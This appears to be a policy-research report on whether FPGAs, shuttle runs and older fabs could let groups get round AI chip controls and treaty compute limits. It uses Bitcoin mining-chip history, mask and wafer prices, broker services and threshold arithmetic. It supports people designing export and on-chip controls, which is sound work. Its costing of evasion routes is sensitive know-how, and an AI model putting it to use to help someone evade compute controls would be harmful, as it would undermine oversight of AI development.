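| Ma and colleagues, CD-LLM | One V80, eight U250s | Llama-3.1-70B | 3.45 bits on average | 2,722 for 256 users | 0.48 | Eight A100s were 1.4 times as fast |

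### Training

Training processes large batches of text, so it depends on arithmetic much more than on reading weights. It takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out at

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

A slightly larger run of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, would take about 5,300 card-years on FPGA cards that each sustained 6 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a year. H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about 80 card-years. The 40% is in line with published results. *DTX* (2026) collects figures of 21% to 46% for large training runs, and about 50% for heavily optimised software.

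Six trillion operations per second is a fairly generous figure for a V80. It exceeds the card's peak at He and colleagues' clock speed of 250 MHz. At 600 MHz, the speed of Ma and colleagues' multipliers, the peak would be about 13 trillion, and a training run would have to sustain nearly half of that. Zhang and colleagues list the V80 at 58 trillion 32-bit operations per second, but this figure is probably for lower precision, because they also list the A100's 16-bit speed of 312 trillion as 32-bit. Even if a V80 could sustain all 58 trillion, the run would take about 550 card-years.

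Lower precision is the most obvious way to speed up training on FPGAs, but it wouldn't close the gap with H100s. Ma and colleagues' U250s reached about 83% of their peak of 60 trillion operations per second during matrix multiplication. At that rate, 10^24 operations would take about 640 card-years. Those operations use 3- or 4-bit weights, which work for running a finished model but are very hard to train with. Each training step changes a weight by a tiny amount, and coarse rounding can erase the change. H100s can also train at lower precision, and with 8-bit arithmetic they would need about 40 card-years, a sixteenth of what the FPGAs would need.

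Memory and communication would widen the gap. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for every parameter, to hold the weight, its latest correction and a record of past corrections. An 8-billion-parameter model would therefore need 128 GB, or at least four V80s, not counting intermediate results. The cards would also have to exchange corrections throughout the run. A U250 has two network ports, and Ma and colleagues find that network delay is the main reason their multipliers sit idle, even with only nine cards. Their system scaled well, running 7.6 times as fast with eight U250s as with one, but thousands of cards would be much harder to coordinate.

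FPGAs are also too expensive to be appealing. Ma and colleagues price their nine FPGA cards at $95,000, or about $10,600 each, and A100s at $17,000 each. Finishing the 10^24 run in a year would take about $56 million of FPGA cards, compared with $4.3 million for about 250 A100s running at 40% of their peak. At 190 watts per card, the FPGAs alone could draw about one megawatt, 13 times as much as the A100s. The buyer would also have to find thousands of high-end cards when supply is already tight.

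Existing experiments have used far smaller models. *LocalTrain* (2026) trained a small image-recognition network on a KV260 board in 78 minutes. The board used 40% less energy than Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for devices such as robots, but took 1.86 times as long. *Ultra Memory-Efficient On-FPGA Training of Transformers via Tensor-Compressed Optimization* (2025) estimated that a GPU would use about 1.3 times as much energy as an FPGA to train small, heavily compressed language models. *NeuronFabric* (2026) trained a language model with 334,000 parameters, about 24,000 times fewer than Llama-3.1-8B, but did so in software to prepare for a planned FPGA version.

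Fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, needs far less arithmetic than training one from scratch. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on another 10 million tokens takes about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, or 22 hours at 6 trillion operations per second. The model would still have to fit in memory, and someone would have to write the training software for the FPGA. Both are much smaller problems than training from scratch, so a rule that relied on the difficulty of training with FPGAs would not stop people from modifying models they already had.

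### What each actor could do

A small group could run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The U55C results show that one card can run models like Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits should fit on a V80, which has 32 GB of memory. *SpeedLLM* (2025) gives the price of a U280 as about $8,000. Design work is also becoming less of an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues used a library of ready-made parts to build their complete system in under two months with about 1,000 lines of code, although they already had a lot of expertise.

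The group would still depend on AMD's design software, because free tools don't fully support these cards. The chips that free tools do support are older and usually have much slower memory. A single DDR3 module, at about 13 GB per second, would limit an 8-billion-parameter model to three tokens per second.

An FPGA is an expensive way to run a small model. Ma and colleagues price an RTX 3090, a gaming GPU, at $1,500. That is less than a fifth of the price of a U280 FPGA card, and the RTX 3090 has twice the memory bandwidth. If controls covered only data-centre chips, someone who wanted to avoid them would do better to buy a gaming GPU. Using an FPGA would make sense only if gaming GPUs had controls too, or if the buyer already owned the FPGA.

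A company could afford the nine-card system and serve a 70-billion-parameter model to a few hundred people, though it would save little money by doing so. Ma and colleagues estimate a cost of $0.240 per million tokens over five years, compared with $0.251 on A100s. Their much lower headline figure of $0.068 assumes custom boards and the bulk prices that chip vendors offer on orders of 5,000 to 10,000 FPGAs. But the system would not exceed even MIRI's limit of 16 H100s. It has about 4,000 TPP if its operations are counted as 8-bit, a quarter of one H100's.

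Much larger open models would need more cards, mainly to hold the weights. Yang and colleagues mention Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters and mostly 4-bit weights. It would take up about 1.5 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 24 U250s or 47 V80s. A company or state could buy that many, but connecting them and running the model at a useful speed would take substantial engineering.

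Frontier training is out of reach for all three. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the former US reporting threshold, would take 530,000 card-years on the same assumptions. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls over time, but that helps people with GPUs just as much. A state with the money for half a million FPGA cards would get far more from making or smuggling AI chips. FPGAs are therefore a much bigger problem for an agreement that restricts who may run existing models than for one that restricts training new ones.

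## How Bitcoin mining moved from processors to FPGAs to custom chips

Bitcoin miners began with ordinary processors in 2009, then moved to graphics chips, FPGAs and, by early 2013, custom chips. The first custom chips came from small new firms, which raised money online and used manufacturing processes about a decade old. This is the best-documented case of outsiders getting computing chips made at older fabs. But a mining chip needs hardly any of the memory, links or software that an AI chip needs.

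### What a miner computes

Bitcoin records payments in a chain of blocks. To add a block, a miner must find a number that gives a small enough result when it is combined with the block's header and run through SHA-256 twice. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into a 256-bit number called a hash. Nobody knows how to predict which numbers will work, so miners try them one after another. The first to succeed earns new bitcoins and the fees from the block's payments. About every two weeks, the network adjusts the difficulty so that a block takes 10 minutes on average, however much hardware is mining.

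Each pass consists of 64 rounds of additions, rotations and simple logic on 32-bit numbers. A designer can give every round its own circuit and connect the circuits in a line, so that one attempt finishes every clock cycle. The designer then fits as many copies of this line on the chip as possible. The copies need almost no memory, and they don't need to communicate because no attempt depends on another. ZeptoBars (2013), a site that photographs the insides of chips, examined an early mining chip and found a single mass of logic with no memory blocks.

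### Four kinds of hardware in four years

Taylor (2017), a computer architect at the University of Washington, dates the first public mining program for graphics chips to September 2010, the first open-source FPGA miner to June 2011 and the first custom-chip miner to January 2013. The table combines Taylor's figures with those in *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing* (Xie, Davidson and colleagues, 2018). The figures in the last row come from the manufacturer, Bitdeer.

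| Period | Example | Billion hashes per second | Joules per billion hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2009 | Two Intel Core i7 processors | 0.13 | 2,400 |
| From 2010 | AMD 7970 graphics card | 0.68 | 300 to 420 |
| From 2011 | Board with four Xilinx Spartan-6 FPGAs | 0.86 | 45 to 70 |
| Early 2013 | One ASICMiner chip, 130 nm | 0.33 | 7.6 |
| Mid-2013 | One BitFury chip, 55 nm | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| By 2017 | Bitmain Antminer S9 (189 chips, 16 nm) | 13,500 | 0.098 |
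| 2026 | Bitdeer SEALMINER A4 Ultra Hydro | 886,000 | 0.0095 |

The processors and graphics card are later models than the first miners used, and some of the power figures cover only the chips while others cover whole machines. The trend is still clear, with today's best machines using about 1/250,000 as much energy per hash as the processors and 1/800 as much as the first custom chips. Bitmain's S23 Hyd is about as efficient as Bitdeer's machine, using 9.5 joules per trillion hashes, according to ViaBTC's *Best Bitcoin Miners in 2026*.

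The whole Bitcoin network started at about 7 million hashes per second. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reported that by late July 2026 it was running at about 868 billion billion hashes per second, after falling roughly 12% from its peak. If every machine were as efficient as Bitdeer's best, the network would still draw about 8 gigawatts.

FPGAs had only about a year and a half before custom chips overtook them. They cost more per hash than graphics cards, which were made on newer processes and sold in far larger numbers. But FPGAs used as little as a fifth of the energy, so according to Taylor their total cost was no higher after a year or two. ASICMiner's custom chip was made on a process three generations older than that of the 45-nanometre Spartan-6 FPGA, yet it used between a sixth and a ninth of the energy per hash.

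In a 2019 talk, *ASIC design for mining*, Vorick, who ran the mining-chip company Obelisk, said FPGAs perform about 100 times worse than custom chips. This was a loose estimate, but it is close to the roughly 120-fold loss that Kuon and Rose's measurements imply for plain logic.

FPGAs also let a firm test its circuit on real hardware and build a reputation with customers before paying for a set of masks. The first custom chips loosely followed FPGA miners, and two of the first three firms to sell or run them, Avalon and Butterfly Labs, had roots in FPGA mining.

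### How the first custom miners were made

Miners compete for a fixed number of new bitcoins, so a machine earns less as others join. Taylor calculates that if mining difficulty grows at its average historical rate, a machine makes 57% of its lifetime earnings in its first three months and 25% in the next three. A chip that arrived half a year late therefore lost most of its value. This explains why the first firms moved so fast and took so many risks.

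Butterfly Labs, from Kansas, was the first to announce a product. In June 2012 it began taking orders for machines with a 65-nanometre chip from GlobalFoundries, and took more than $250,000 on the first day. The masks cost about $500,000. The company planned to ship that November but didn't send out the first units until April 2013, according to AnandTech's *The Rush to Bitcoin ASICs*. The foundry, the packaging firm and Butterfly Labs all contributed to the delays. The chip also drew four to eight times as much power as expected, so the company had to redesign every machine. It cleared the backlog around November 2013.

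Three Chinese founders started ASICMiner in July 2012, partly to stop Butterfly Labs from becoming the only supplier. They chose the older and cheaper 130-nanometre process. In August they raised about $160,000 by selling shares on an online exchange that dealt in bitcoins. They finished the specifications in September, sent the layout for manufacture soon afterwards and showed a packaged chip on 28 December. By 14 February 2013, a little over seven months after they started, they had machines mining at 2 trillion hashes per second. ASICMiner at first ran its own machines instead of selling them, which saved time on packaging, shipping and customer support. It accounted for up to 30% of the network, according to AnandTech.

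Avalon delivered a machine to a customer before either of the other two. *The Insane Bitcoin ASIC Race* (mrb, 2013) describes it as a very small project run by two people who had already designed and sold FPGA miners. They sold 300 machines in advance at about $1,300 each, or $390,000 in total, and had TSMC make the chip on a 110-nanometre process. The first machine reached a Bitcoin developer on 30 January 2013, less than three weeks after the target date. It was earning about $210 a day, enough to pay for itself in a week. Avalon later sold bare chips too, in more than 100 batches of 10,000, or over a million chips in total.

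Mining chips were cheap to develop because their design was simple. In *ASIC Development Costs are Lower Than You Think*, mrb (2013) collected the firms' own figures for developing a chip and producing a small first batch: about $150,000 at 130 nanometres, $200,000 to $300,000 at 110 and $500,000 at 65. These were Chinese prices, and mrb doubted that anyone could match the lowest one in the United States or Europe. One reader with experience of chip projects said they had never seen a team anywhere complete a design for under $500,000. mrb agreed that most chips would cost more than a mining chip.

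Other projects failed. bASIC took orders for a 90-nanometre machine that it planned to ship in November 2012, but ran into technical trouble and shut down while still refunding customers. At least two other projects announced chips that never appeared. BitFury perhaps took the biggest gamble. Its 55-nanometre chip was its designer's first, and the schedule was so tight that the team skipped the usual trial run on a shared wafer and paid for full production masks straight away. ZeptoBars' *Bitfury* (2013) reported that the chip worked first time.

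BitFury's chip also used less energy per hash than the first 28-nanometre miners, which came out a few months later. HashFast and CoinTerra, two US start-ups that developed such miners, went out of business, partly because BitFury had already deployed so many chips. Good design had made up for a manufacturing process about two generations older. According to Vorick, competitive Bitcoin chips depend on engineers who place wires by hand, which can give results two to five times better than software. Placing wires by hand takes 6 to 12 months for a simple chip and is not feasible for a complex one. An AI accelerator's multiply-add unit might be small enough to wire this way, but the rest of the chip would not be.

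### What carries over to AI chips

Bitcoin mining is good evidence that people with money can find chip designers and foundries quickly. Custom miners appeared 19 months after the first open-source FPGA miner, and the first firms to make them had neither a track record in chipmaking nor a large company behind them. Someone seeking AI chips without on-chip controls today might have far more money than ASICMiner's $160,000, and could start from a published design.

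Taylor (2013), in *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon*, hoped that the same thing would happen in many other fields. Taylor has since written that the prediction came true, because every big data-centre company, including Google, Facebook and Alibaba, is developing its own chips. But these are large, established companies, and the AI customers who moved to custom chips were mostly ones who could afford large engineering teams.

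Memory is a large part of the reason. A mining chip can devote nearly all of its area to hashing. In Google's first TPU, the grid of multiply-add units took up a quarter of the chip, while a memory for intermediate data took up a third. The TPU also needed 8 GB of external memory, and its successor moved to high-bandwidth memory.

Licensing the circuits that connect an AI chip to memory and a host computer is also expensive. According to Xie and colleagues, typical late-2016 licence fees at 130 nanometres came to about $525,000 for the controllers and signalling circuits for external memory and a PCIe link, compared with $290,000 for the masks. A mining chip may need no licensed circuits beyond the basic gates, which foundries usually provide free on older processes. An AI start-up with Avalon's budget could have paid for the masks but not these licences as well.

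Mining also needs almost none of the fast links and compiler software that large AI models depend on. Inside an Antminer S9, a control board sends the same block header to 189 chips, which return any solutions they find. A mining machine runs one program for its whole life and is easy to test, since a chip that finds valid hashes at the expected rate must be working.

Custom mining chips also faced unusually weak competition. ASICMiner's 130-nanometre chip was 40 times as energy-efficient as a 28-nanometre graphics chip, because the graphics chip had no circuits designed for SHA-256. Even the first AI chips brought a smaller gain. A server with Google's first TPU did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as one with Nvidia's K80, a graphics chip made on a similar process. Nvidia has since added matrix-multiplication circuits to its products, so a new custom chip would have to compete with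 hardware already specialised for AI.

Raw operation counts can therefore be misleading. A double hash takes a few thousand simple operations, so an S23 Hyd, at 580 trillion hashes per second, performs more than a thousand times as many operations per second as an H100, but none of those operations are useful for a neural network. Mining companies such as Hut 8 and Core Scientific have been moving into AI by supplying electricity and sites for data centres, but the AI work needs different chips.

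In one respect, FPGAs are better suited to AI than their history in mining suggests. Custom chips ended FPGA mining by raising the mining difficulty until FPGAs earned less than their electricity cost. An FPGA running a language model produces the same amount of text however fast other people's chips are. If evaders could get FPGAs but not custom chips, they could keep using the FPGAs for years.

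The biggest difference is that nobody was trying to stop the miners. ASICMiner explained its plans on public forums and answered hundreds of questions from possible investors, and Avalon took orders through an online store. TSMC and GlobalFoundries had no reason to turn down the work. A group trying to evade an AI agreement could not safely seek investors in public, and would have to mislead the foundry or find one that didn't care. Some mining firms kept secrets. BitFury's designer was anonymous at first, and 21 Inc, another US start-up, revealed little about the 22-nanometre chip it is thought to have had by late 2013. But both were hiding from competitors and the public, which is much easier than hiding a chip's purpose from the company that makes it.

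### A few designers and two foundries

Older fabs were good enough for only a short time. Miners had 28-nanometre chips by October 2013 and 16-nanometre ones by mid-2015, and each new generation made the last one unprofitable. By 2019, Vorick considered 28-nanometre chips generally uncompetitive. Up-front foundry costs, including masks, were $3 million to $5 million for a 16- or 14-nanometre chip, at least ten times what Avalon had paid to develop its first chip.

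Most of the early firms disappeared. Taylor counted more than 37 attempts to make mining chips by 2017, but only two main publicly known contenders at 16 nanometres, BitFury and Bitmain. Gerard's *From Sia* (2018) recounts that Vorick wrote in June 2017 that a single company produced 80% of all Bitcoin mining chips. Spark's *Bitcoin Mining Hardware Comparison* says that four manufacturers dominate in 2026. Chip fabrication is even more concentrated, and Vorick named TSMC and Samsung as the only two foundries that really mattered. Scarce supply also helped the large firms. DSHR's Blog (2018) points out that manufacturers serve their best customers first, so small buyers get new hardware after its most profitable months.

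A government that wanted a control in every new mining chip could now start with four designers and two foundries. In early 2013 it would have had to regulate start-ups using several older processes, and their chips would have been running before it had written a rule. Concentration in mining also came from competition over energy costs. Someone who only wanted to run a forbidden AI model could accept higher electricity bills and keep using an older fab, so the same control points might not appear.

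The mining industry has discussed something similar to an on-chip control. Vorick described an idea from the Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell, in which a manufacturer secretly builds a second version of the hash function into its chips. If another maker's chips were being used to attack the network, Bitcoin's developers could switch everyone to the second version, making those chips useless while the ones with the hidden circuit kept working. Vorick thought the politics would be a nightmare, but the technical idea is sound because a mining chip is worth something only if the network accepts its hashes. AI chips don't depend on a network in this way, so one without on-chip controls would keep working whatever everyone else decided.

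## Ordering a small batch of custom chips

Anyone with a few thousand dollars and a small design can order custom chips from a factory. Most shared production runs deliver 20 to 1,000 chips per customer, enough to test a design but too few for a large AI cluster. Larger quantities usually require a production run with its own masks, which costs a few million dollars at 28 nanometres. Design work, memory and packaging cost extra.

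### Why the first chip is expensive

A set of masks normally works for only one design, and the customer pays for the whole set whether the order is for ten chips or ten million. Masks for finer processes are more expensive because their patterns are smaller. Finer processes also need more masks because the fab has to print some layers in several passes.

In lecture slides for a chip design course at the University of California, Davis, Baas quotes 2016 estimates from AMD's technology chief. Tekmos, a chip vendor, covers older processes in a 2016 blog post, *Choosing an Affordable ASIC Technology*, and SemiAnalysis covers newer ones in *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*.

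| Process | Cost of a mask set | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | $35,000 | Tekmos |
| 110 nm | $100,000 | Tekmos |
| 65 nm | $400,000 | Tekmos |
| 28 nm | $2 million | Baas |
| 16/14 nm | $4 million | Baas |
| 7 nm | $8 million to $10 million | Baas |
| 3 nm | About $40 million | SemiAnalysis |

A 5-nanometre set should cost between the last two figures. The estimates for the oldest processes may be low, since Xie and colleagues put a 130-nanometre set at $290,000 in late 2016.

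Design work can cost much more than the masks. *Improving Chip Design Enablement for Universities in Europe* (2025) gives costs from $5 million for a production-ready 130-nanometre chip to $725 million for a 2-nanometre one. *Chiplet Cloud* (2023) estimates about $35 million for a 7-nanometre language-model accelerator, including masks, design software, licences, packaging, server design and labour. The early Bitcoin miners spent as little as $150,000 on a 130-nanometre chip, but their chips were unusually simple. An AI chip with external memory would probably cost more than the miners' chips but less than a commercial product.

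Much of the labour goes into verification, or checking the design before manufacture. Nobody can fix a misplaced wire afterwards, so a serious mistake can mean new masks and several more months of waiting. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues, 2026) describes the precautions five European universities take when they put student designs on a shared chip. Students simulate their own block, then staff simulate the whole chip and test it on an FPGA, because a block that passes its own simulation can still fail alongside real software and peripherals. Each block has a separate reset and clock control, so a faulty one doesn't stop the others from working.

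### Sharing a wafer

On a multi-project wafer, a broker combines many customers' designs into one set of masks, and each customer pays for the area they use. Europractice's *MPW Fabrication* puts the saving at 90 to 95% of the cost of a full prototype run. Engineers call these runs shuttles because they follow a fixed schedule.

Europractice is the main European broker. According to Tyndall's *Europractice 2.0 secures EU funding until September 2028*, it offers more than 90 technologies, and over 600 universities and research institutes use it each year. Companies can use it too, usually at higher prices. Its 2026 calendar includes processes from 350 nanometres down to TSMC's 7 nanometres. Some TSMC shuttles are so full that customers may have to join a waiting list. For the August 2026 run at 28 nanometres, Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2025) lists a reservation deadline of 27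 April, tapeout on 11 August and estimated shipment on 1 November.

CMP, a long-established broker in Grenoble, France, now seems to operate as CIME-P. Pezzarossa and colleagues list CIME-P alongside Europractice as a source of shared runs and design tools for universities. The two are closely connected, since Grenoble's engineering school belongs to the Europractice consortium and CIME-P takes some of Europractice's orders.

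MOSIS, at the University of Southern California, pioneered the shared wafer in 1981. It relaunched as MOSIS 2.0 and now offers more than 35 shuttles, according to *MOSIS Partners With GlobalFoundries, Extending 40-Year Prototyping Legacy* (James, 2026). Under a July 2026 agreement, its customers can start on a shared GlobalFoundries run and move to full production with their own masks.

Foundries also sell places on their own shuttles. *Chipstitch* (Kim, Yarzada and colleagues, 2025) compares prices for Intel's 16-nanometre shuttle, TSMC processes through the broker Muse, and several cheaper services. Eligibility varies. For example, NW-AI Hub (2026), a US research programme, plans a 28-nanometre shuttle for 20 to 25 selected projects, all from US entities.

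The cheapest services use the open design kits for 130- and 180-nanometre processes. ChipFoundry sells space on SkyWater's 130-nanometre process. Customers of wafer.space's *GF180MCU Run 3* get 1,000 chips made on GlobalFoundries' 180-nanometre process. Tiny Tapeout divides a chip into small tiles so hundreds of hobbyists and students can share it. IHP runs low-cost shared manufacturing runs, called shuttles, for open-source designs at 130 nanometres.

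| Service and process | Smallest area and its price | Chips per customer | Wait after the design deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europractice, TSMC 28 nm | 1 mm², €10,609 | 100 | About 3 months |
| Europractice, TSMC 16 nm | 1 mm², €30,592 | Not listed | About 3 months |
| Europractice, GlobalFoundries 12 nm | 4 mm², €110,000 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Intel 16 nm | 4 mm², $80,000 | Not listed | Not listed |
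| IHP 130 nm, open-source designs | €1,000 to €1,500 per mm² | 20 | 6 to 8 months |
| ChipFoundry, SkyWater 130 nm | 10 mm², $10,000 to $15,000 | About 100 | 6 to 9 months |
| wafer.space, GlobalFoundries 180 nm | 4.9 mm², $2,000 to $3,000 | 1,000 | About 5 months |
| Tiny Tapeout, 130 or 180 nm | 0.016 mm² (130 nm), $80 plus a kit | Usually one, on a board | 6 to 12 months |

The Europractice prices are standard rates, and universities that use it often pay less. wafer.space charges $7,000 to $8,000 for a thousand full-size chips of 20 square millimetres each. Customers receive bare chips but can have them mounted on small circuit boards for another $1,500. Circuit Digest's *Custom Silicon at 7 Dollars* notes that the service includes no testing, design support or standard packaging.

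Deliveries can be late. The first wafer.space run was due to reach customers by 15 March 2026, but wafer.space (2025) was still sorting the chips in mid-April.

### The Efabless closure

Until early 2025, small customers mostly depended on Efabless, which ran low-cost shuttles on SkyWater's process. It shut down without warning because of "funding challenges", Halfacree reported in *Open Source Silicon Project Tiny Tapeout Hits Trouble*. A funding round it had expected to complete had fallen through.

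The closure left three of Tiny Tapeout's chip runs unfinished. Tiny Tapeout's *Efabless shuts down* reported that one batch was waiting for packaging, another was still in SkyWater's fab, and a third had not yet gone to manufacture. ChipFoundry acquired the first batch and had it packaged, and the chips shipped in December 2025, 15 months after that run had closed. By September 2025, Tiny Tapeout (2025) considered the second batch unlikely to be finished and had cancelled the third run.

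Most of the digital designs survived because their source code could be used with another process. Tiny Tapeout moved them to an IHP shuttle within a few months. But German public money had paid for the run, so customers could only borrow the chips for up to two years and use them in the EU or Switzerland. Cadence also started a SkyWater shuttle, which SkyWater's *Lowering Barriers to Silicon* announced as a route for students, researchers and start-ups. That shuttle delivered only 40 bare chips per slot.

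Longer-lasting replacements soon followed. Two Efabless veterans founded ChipFoundry, which announced in September that it had bought Efabless's technology and 15 patents (ChipFoundry 2025). According to Tiny Tapeout, ChipFoundry's shuttles run only if customers fill at least half the slots; otherwise the designs wait for the next shuttle. Tim Ansell, who had started Google's free shuttles, launched wafer.space, which delivers about ten times as many chips per order as the SkyWater and IHP shuttles, according to Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space*.

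Demand recovered too. Tiny Tapeout's regular runs that closed in 2024 contained 862 designs, and those that had closed by the start of December 2026 contained 1,892. Prices are higher, however. In 2025 Tiny Tapeout estimated that it would need about 50 times its volume to get the old Efabless price. A government that shut down one of these brokers could therefore expect to delay the broker's customers by months, but probably not to stop them from making chips.

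### From prototype to production

A shuttle is an expensive way to buy computing power. Kim and colleagues list a price of $13,800 per square millimetre for TSMC's 28-nanometre process, so a shuttle run for a 100-square-millimetre AI chip would cost $1.38 million. PSI, a Swiss research institute, says the standard delivery through Europractice is 100 chips. If Muse delivered as many, each would cost $13,800.

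For a dedicated run, the company would first work out how many chips fit on a round wafer 300 millimetres across. A common approximation subtracts the incomplete chips at the edge:

π × 150² ÷ 100 − π × 300 ÷ √(2 × 100) ≈ 707 − 67 = 640 chips per wafer.

Some of these will have defects. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* assumes that 60 to 75% of chips work on a 28-nanometre wafer when each measures 520 square millimetres. A smaller chip is less likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, even the lower figure implies that about 90% of the 100-square-millimetre chips work, or 576 per wafer. An order of 300 wafers would then produce 172,800 working chips. With the paper's figures of $4,500 per wafer and $2 million to $3 million for masks, the cost per chip is

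($2.5 million + 300 × $4,500) ÷ 172,800 ≈ $22.

| | Shuttle | Dedicated run of 300 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100, untested | 172,800 working |
| Total manufacturing cost | $1.38 million | $3.85 million |
| Cost per chip | $13,800 | $22 |

The production run costs less than three times as much and delivers over 1,700 times as many chips. Neither price includes design, packaging or testing. The wafer price is uncertain, since Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed* gives an older estimate of only $3,984 for a more advanced 16-nanometre wafer. But even doubling the $4,500 wafer price would add $8 per chip.

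Shuttles are also uneconomical for large chips. At $13,800 per square millimetre, a chip larger than about 180 square millimetres costs more on a shuttle than a $2.5 million set of masks. A company making a large AI accelerator might therefore skip the shuttle, as BitFury did with its mining chip, or prototype only a small part of the design. Once it has paid for the masks, it can order more wafers relatively cheaply.

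The cheapest shuttles offer very little computing power. One design on the second wafer.space run, SlugTPU, has an 8 × 8 grid of multiply-add units. If it handles 8-bit numbers at 50 MHz, a thousand copies would provide about 51 TPP, or about 1/300 of an H100. Kim and colleagues propose making prototypes cheaper by fitting 25 or more designs on one chip, with a projected entry price of $200 at 16 nanometres. Only one design would run at a time, and its connection to the outside would be slow, so customers could measure their circuit but wouldn't get a useful processor.

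The number of chips produced matters more when each chip is more capable. Google's first TPU, a 28-nanometre chip for inference, had a peak of about 740 TPP. On paper, a hundred of them would equal fewer than five H100s. It would take about 340 to reach the limit of 16 H100s in MIRI's draft treaty, and about 16,000 to reach the threshold in the US remote-access rule. A very small production run could therefore reach the strict treaty limit.

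One option between a shuttle and a full production run is to make many wafers from shared masks. Before it closed, Efabless advertised up to 100,000 parts made this way, using 200 to 400 wafers. Most of each wafer would have gone to other customers' chips, so this suited small, simple products better than large accelerators.

### How visible a production order would be

Production orders are easier to monitor than shuttle designs because there are fewer of them and each usually has its own masks, contract and delivery schedule. But they are not rare. Fraunhofer IIS's *Foundry Services* describes hundreds of small-volume projects of 200 to a million chips, with an average of about 50,000, so an order for 16,000 AI chips would not stand out by the number of chips.

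The order would stand out more for the amount of silicon it needs. Fraunhofer IIS calculates that 25 wafers yield 250,000 chips of 7 square millimetres, so 16,000 chips of that size would take fewer than two wafers. The first TPU was up to about 330 square millimetres, and 16,000 of them would take roughly 110 to 130 wafers. That is a big order for a broker serving small customers, but a small one for a large fab, which may process tens of thousands of wafers a month. If the foundry looked at the chip's size and layout, it would probably learn more from them than from the number of wafers.

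### Memory, packaging and boards

The buyer pays separately for packaging, testing, memory, circuit boards, power supplies and cooling. For a simple package, *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* estimates $8 for packaging and $4 for testing. A version with eight chiplets adds $35 for an interposer (a base with fine wiring that connects the chips) and $12 for assembly. These estimates are for a design that builds a model's weights into its circuits, so an ordinary AI chip would need more memory.

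The manufacturing process limits which memory a chip can use. Tekmos wrote in 2016 that a DDR4 memory interface needs a 65-nanometre process and a fourth-generation PCIe link needs a 28-nanometre one. Customers of the open 130- and 180-nanometre shuttles would have to use slower connections. An order of 16,000 chips with 8 GB of ordinary memory each, as on the first TPU, would need about 128 terabytes.

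High-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be much harder to obtain than 28-nanometre logic chips, which many fabs can make. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all HBM and sell most of their output to large AI chip companies. HBM also needs advanced packaging to connect it to the processor. This packaging is scarce too, and TSMC does much of it for AI chips. A chip made on an older process can still use HBM, as AMD's 28-nanometre graphics chip did in 2015.

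Circuit boards and simple packages are easy to buy from many suppliers, and ordinary memory is widely available through distributors. An evader would therefore probably settle for ordinary memory, even though each chip would then generate text from a large model much more slowly.

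## How much AI computing older manufacturing processes can deliver

A 28-nanometre chip designed for AI could probably train models at about 1/26 of an H100's speed, and would use around 11 times as much electricity for the same work. The silicon would still be cheap. About 400 wafers would hold enough of these chips to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a year. Connecting the chips and writing software for them would be harder than making them. Existing 28-nanometre graphics cards are much slower, at about 1/150 of an H100's speed.

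### What a newer process improves

Besides packing transistors more densely, a newer process reduces the energy of each operation. That energy depends on the circuit's capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage) and on the square of the voltage:

energy per operation ∝ capacitance × voltage².

*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), a study of which process suits which kind of custom chip, gives figures for eight processes. Between 130 and 90 nanometres, capacitance fell by a factor of 1.44 and the voltage dropped from 1.2 to 1.0 volts. Energy per operation is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it fell by a factor of 2.1. Between 90 and 65 nanometres, the voltage stayed at 1.0 volts and energy per operation fell by a factor of only 1.4. Voltages have barely changed since, largely because transistors leak too much current at very low voltages.

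Their figures stop at 16 nanometres. *Defying Moore*, a modelling study of whether AI chips need advanced processes, extends the range to 3 nanometres. Multiplying the two series gives a rough scale, if the study's power figures are taken as a measure of energy per operation.

| Process | Transistors in the same area (130 nm = 1) | Energy per operation (130 nm = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 1 | 100 |
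| 90 nm | 2.1 | 48 |
| 65 nm | 4 | 35 |
| 40 nm | 11 | 17 |
| 28 nm | 22 | 12 |
| 16 nm | 70 | 5.5 |
| 12 nm | 81 | 4.3 |
| 7 nm | 200 | 2.6 |
| 5 nm | 370 | 1.8 |
| 3 nm | 580 | 1.8 |

These numbers are uncertain, especially the densities. In *DeepScaleTool*, Sarangi and Baas (2021) fitted curves to Intel's published data and found that a circuit shrinks by a factor of 755 from 130 to 7 nanometres. An older academic method gives a factor of 110. Sarangi and Baas consider their own figure more accurate, but it describes one company's processes, and companies name their nodes differently.

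Real chips have gained less than the table suggests. Nvidia's Titan X, a 28-nanometre graphics card from 2015, has 8 billion transistors on 601 square millimetres. The H100, on a 5-nanometre-class process, has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres. That is 7.4 times the density, where the table implies 17. Energy efficiency has also improved less. When Google's engineers reviewed three generations of their own AI chips, they put the average improvement in energy per operation from 45 to 7 nanometres at 2.6 times, according to Cadence. The table implies nearly 7 times from 40 to 7. According to the notes of kevins981 (2021), in *#10 Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, multipliers improved by 2.1 to 3.2 times and wires by less than 2. So someone stuck with an older process may lose less than the table indicates.

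### Memory and links

Memory bandwidth depends mainly on the memory chips and how they connect to the processor, so a newer logic process does little to increase it. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google's first TPU had only 34 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to its external memory, and that this limited four of the six applications tested. The paper estimates that the graphics memory of Nvidia's K80 would have tripled the TPU's real speed.

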